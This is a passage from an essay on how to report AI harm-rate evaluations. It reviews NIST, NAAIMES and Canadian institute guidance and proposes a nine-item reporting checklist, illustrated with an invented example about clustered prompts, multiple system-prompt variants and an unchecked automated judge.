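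NIST released the first public draft of AI 800-2, its guide to automated benchmark tests, on January 30, 2026, and accepted comments until March 31, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guide was apparently still a draft in July, when joint guidance from several governments' institutes linked to that version.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the draft advises evaluators to qualify their claims and to quantify uncertainty from both the sampled responses and the choice of test questions. The draft also suggests publishing results for each question as well as the average. The comment asks NIST to require repeated runs, which the draft treats as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty. Repeated runs are more useful for judging whether an AI agent is consistent than for estimating an average harm rate.

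The team also asks reports to state how severe the failures are, which a harm rate does not measure. If the 45 improvements in the invented example removed mildly harmful responses and the 27 deteriorations introduced instructions for weapons, the mitigation would have made the model more dangerous.

*Best Practice* (2026) is joint guidance from NAAIMES, a network of institutes in nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that outside evaluators report standard errors or intervals, choose the number of test items with a power analysis, and compare an automated judge with human labels. Evaluators should also record every setting they tried or discarded, and why.

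The NAAIMES guidance doesn't cover the kind of evaluation discussed here. It excludes tests of safeguards, including automated tests of refusals, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also excludes the interpretation of results. Most of its advice still works for harm rates. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to adjust prompts and settings and keeping 20% to 30% for the final test, but this split doesn't work for small test sets.

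In the invented example, that would leave 80 to 120 of the 400 prompts for the final test. Even if they were all independent, the test would have 80% power only to detect a drop of 11 to 13 percentage points from a harm rate of 15%. NAAIMES notes that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more than the percentage. A developer with 400 prompts should therefore tune on a few and keep most for the comparison.

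The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026) covers evaluations more generally. It recommends confidence intervals in almost all of them. It also asks evaluators to explain to what extent people checked any automated judge, and to disclose their relationship with the model's developer.

None of this guidance is binding, and NIST describes its practices as voluntary. The office that drafted them is now called NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its tasks include helping industry develop voluntary standards and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. In November 2026, it requested comments on another draft about measuring how much AI systems help people carry out tasks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that draft.

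The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to imposing an obligation. According to NAAIMES, an appendix to the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. That is, the result must not be an artifact of the test, it must apply outside the test, and others must be able to reproduce it. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law. An evaluator would struggle to demonstrate internal validity without checking the judge, but the three terms are more open to interpretation than a rule requiring sample sizes and intervals would be.

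### Nine items for a claimed reduction

A report that a mitigation reduced harmful outputs should state:

- The counts of harmful responses with and without the mitigation, and of labels that changed in each direction. Readers can calculate the rates and redo the paired test from these, but can't recover them from a percentage.
- The unit of analysis, such as a request, a response or a conversation. Kaur points out that an attacker who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has completed one trial and not a hundred.
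- The number of runs, and what the evaluator repeated. Judging the same responses five times gives no information about how a second round of training would turn out.
- The clusters, with the correlation within them. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether 400 prompts provide as much evidence as 400 independent ones or only 40.
- Every variant tried, including those the developer discarded early, because the best of several looks better than it is.
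- The judge's error rates, measured against human labels separately with and without the mitigation. One accuracy figure for both conditions can hide a judge that became more lenient after the change.
- The effect in percentage points, with an interval that allows for the clusters. A p-value alone doesn't tell a deployer whether the drop is large enough to matter.
- The comparison planned in advance, and where readers can find the plan. Without one, they can't distinguish a prediction from a pattern that someone noticed afterwards.
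- The prior probability needed for a stated false positive risk, and the assumptions used to calculate it. Readers who disagree about the mitigation's chances can compare this number with their own.

Neither NAAIMES nor the Canadian institute asks for the last item, and readers who reject a lump of prior probability at zero will have little use for it. But it takes only half a line and may stop other readers from mistaking the p-value for the probability of a false alarm.

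Kaur's template is much longer, with 22 fields for every model and harm category. It covers a different claim, that a test found no harmful outputs. Besides counts and clusters, it includes the prior odds, the consequences of a wrong decision and how closely the test prompts resemble real use. It also includes how often the same procedure gets harmful responses from models known to be dangerous and from acceptable ones.

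One field gives the strongest claim that the result supports, and evaluators could use it for other tests too. For example, if the concern is a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on AdvBench supports the claim that the odds of elevated risk fell at least tenfold, but if the concern is a rate of 0.01%, it supports only an upper limit on the rate.

When prompts form clusters, Kaur also asks the developer to report both the exact interval for the original counts and an interval from a model that includes the correlation. Both are needed because the exact formula requires a whole number of independent trials, and the effective number is usually a fraction, such as 210.5 in the invented example with ten wordings per request.

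Developers already have the counts that the template requires, but not necessarily the two rates for dangerous and acceptable models, which require further tests. Kaur says developers have all the required data, but acknowledges that the rate for acceptable models is especially hard to estimate. Outside evaluators would also struggle to compare their prompts with real attacks, because there seems to be no large public collection of real attacks.

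### The invented example, reported in full

Suppose the 400 prompts were ten wordings each of 40 requests, with a correlation of 0.1, and the developer had tried five system prompts and picked the best. The nine entries would be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Counts | 60 of 400 responses harmful without the system prompt, 42 of 400 with it; 45 labels improved, 27 got worse |
| Unit of analysis | The request, of which there were 40 |
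| Runs | One response to each wording from each version, judged once; no training |
| Clusters | Ten wordings per request; correlation 0.1, design effect 1.9 |
| Variants | Five system prompts, of which this one had the largest drop |
| Judge | One language model; no human labels |
| Effect | A drop of 4.5 points; 95% interval −1.2 to 10.2, before correcting for the five prompts |
| Planned comparison | None; the developer chose the prompt after seeing the results |
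| Prior needed for a 5% false positive risk | About 93% before correcting for the five prompts, 95% afterwards, assuming symmetric effects |

The statistical results change a lot as the evaluator accounts for the clusters and then for the variants:

| | Prompts treated as independent | Allowing for clusters | Also allowing for five variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval for the drop, in points | 0.4 to 8.6 | −1.2 to 10.2 | −3.0 to 12.0 |
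| p-value | 0.034 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Minimum false positive risk, 50% prior | 24% | 41% | 50% |
| Prior needed for a 5% false positive risk | 86% | 93% | 95% |

The last column uses a 99% interval, which is the Bonferroni correction for five comparisons. In this column, the prior is the probability that at least one of the five prompts works. The p-value of 0.48 assumes the five tests are independent. If all five prompts shared one baseline, it would be about 0.39, but the false positive risk and the required prior would stay the same. Under the bound that assumes symmetric effects, a p-value this large is no evidence against the null hypothesis, so a reader with a prior of 50% stays at 50%.

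Using the more lenient bound for effects in the expected direction would lower the figures that allow for clusters but not for variants from 41% and 93% to 24% and 86%.

A fair sentence for the abstract would be:

> With the best of five system prompts, an automated judge labeled 42 of 400 responses harmful, down from 60 of 400, a drop of 4.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 10.2; p = 0.48 after correction for the five prompts). The test covered only 40 distinct requests and nobody checked the judge's labels, so it does not establish that the prompt reduces harmful outputs.

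Writing that the system prompt doesn't work would be just as wrong. After correction for the five prompts, the test had 80% power only to detect a drop of about 10 percentage points, from 15% to 5%, so it could easily have missed a smaller but useful reduction. To get 80% power to detect a drop of 4.5 points, the developer could test this one prompt on about 130 new requests in ten wordings each, or about 700 in one wording each.

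Human labels could change the result more than any of these corrections, because the judge errors assumed earlier would reduce the estimated drop to 0.5 points.

### Cost, length and box-ticking

Most of the nine items add little work, because evaluators only have to write down what they did. The exceptions are human labels and repeated training. Labeling both responses to 100 prompts would take one person about seven hours, at two minutes per response. Training a large model several times is far more expensive, and a developer who can't afford it can write "one training run" and limit the claim to that model.

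NAAIMES leaves open which steps evaluators with few resources should prioritize. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's institute recommends that evaluators first identify the decision the results will inform and which results would change it, then begin with quick tests. A team choosing among five draft prompts for internal use may need only the counts, but a company that publicly announces a reduction in harmful outputs should report all nine items.

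Secrecy is a better reason to leave some things out. The Canadian AI Safety Institute advises evaluators not to publish dangerous test questions or working jailbreaks. It also advises keeping part of any test set private, because developers may otherwise train future models on it. But evaluators can report all nine items without publishing any requests. They could also release a file with a row for each prompt, containing only the labels before and after the mitigation and a code for the original request. With that file, anyone could recalculate the clustered interval.

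Length is a serious problem for Kaur's template. A developer with 20 harm categories would have to fill in 440 fields per model, and few people would read them. The nine items fit in a small table, which can go in an appendix if the sentence that states the result includes the main limitations. A warning that appears only in the appendix, like the *PACE* paper's warning about single runs, won't reach people who read only the abstract.

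The hardest objection is that people can complete a checklist without understanding it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute warns that overly rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming. In the invented example, the developer could call the four rejected prompts "pilot work" and report only one variant. Software doesn't solve this. Arawjo's evalstats package selects a suitable test automatically, but it can't account for ten spreadsheet rows being wordings of the same request unless the evaluator records that they are.

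Official advice on confidence intervals can also be wrong. The Canadian institute describes a 95% interval as the range of scores to expect if evaluators repeated the test with similar questions. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the interval is 74% to 89%. A second score would fall inside that interval only about five times in six, because both scores vary by chance. The institute also suggests that when two models' intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think one is better, which Greenland and colleagues list as a mistake.

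These mistakes are a reason to publish more of the underlying numbers, so that readers can correct an author's interpretation. Afrasyab completed a detailed reporting checklist but still reported the implausible 55% figure for the first judge. Readers can spot the problem only because Afrasyab also published the unsafe rates.

Evaluators can catch some mistakes earlier by writing part of the report before the test. NAAIMES defines preregistration to include reviewing and approving the planned experiments and draft reports of the results before anyone starts work with the model. Under that definition, the evaluator in the invented example would have had to write the sentence for the abstract with blanks for the numbers, and decide what to conclude if the interval included zero. A reviewer could then have pointed out that 40 requests were too few while there was still time to write more.
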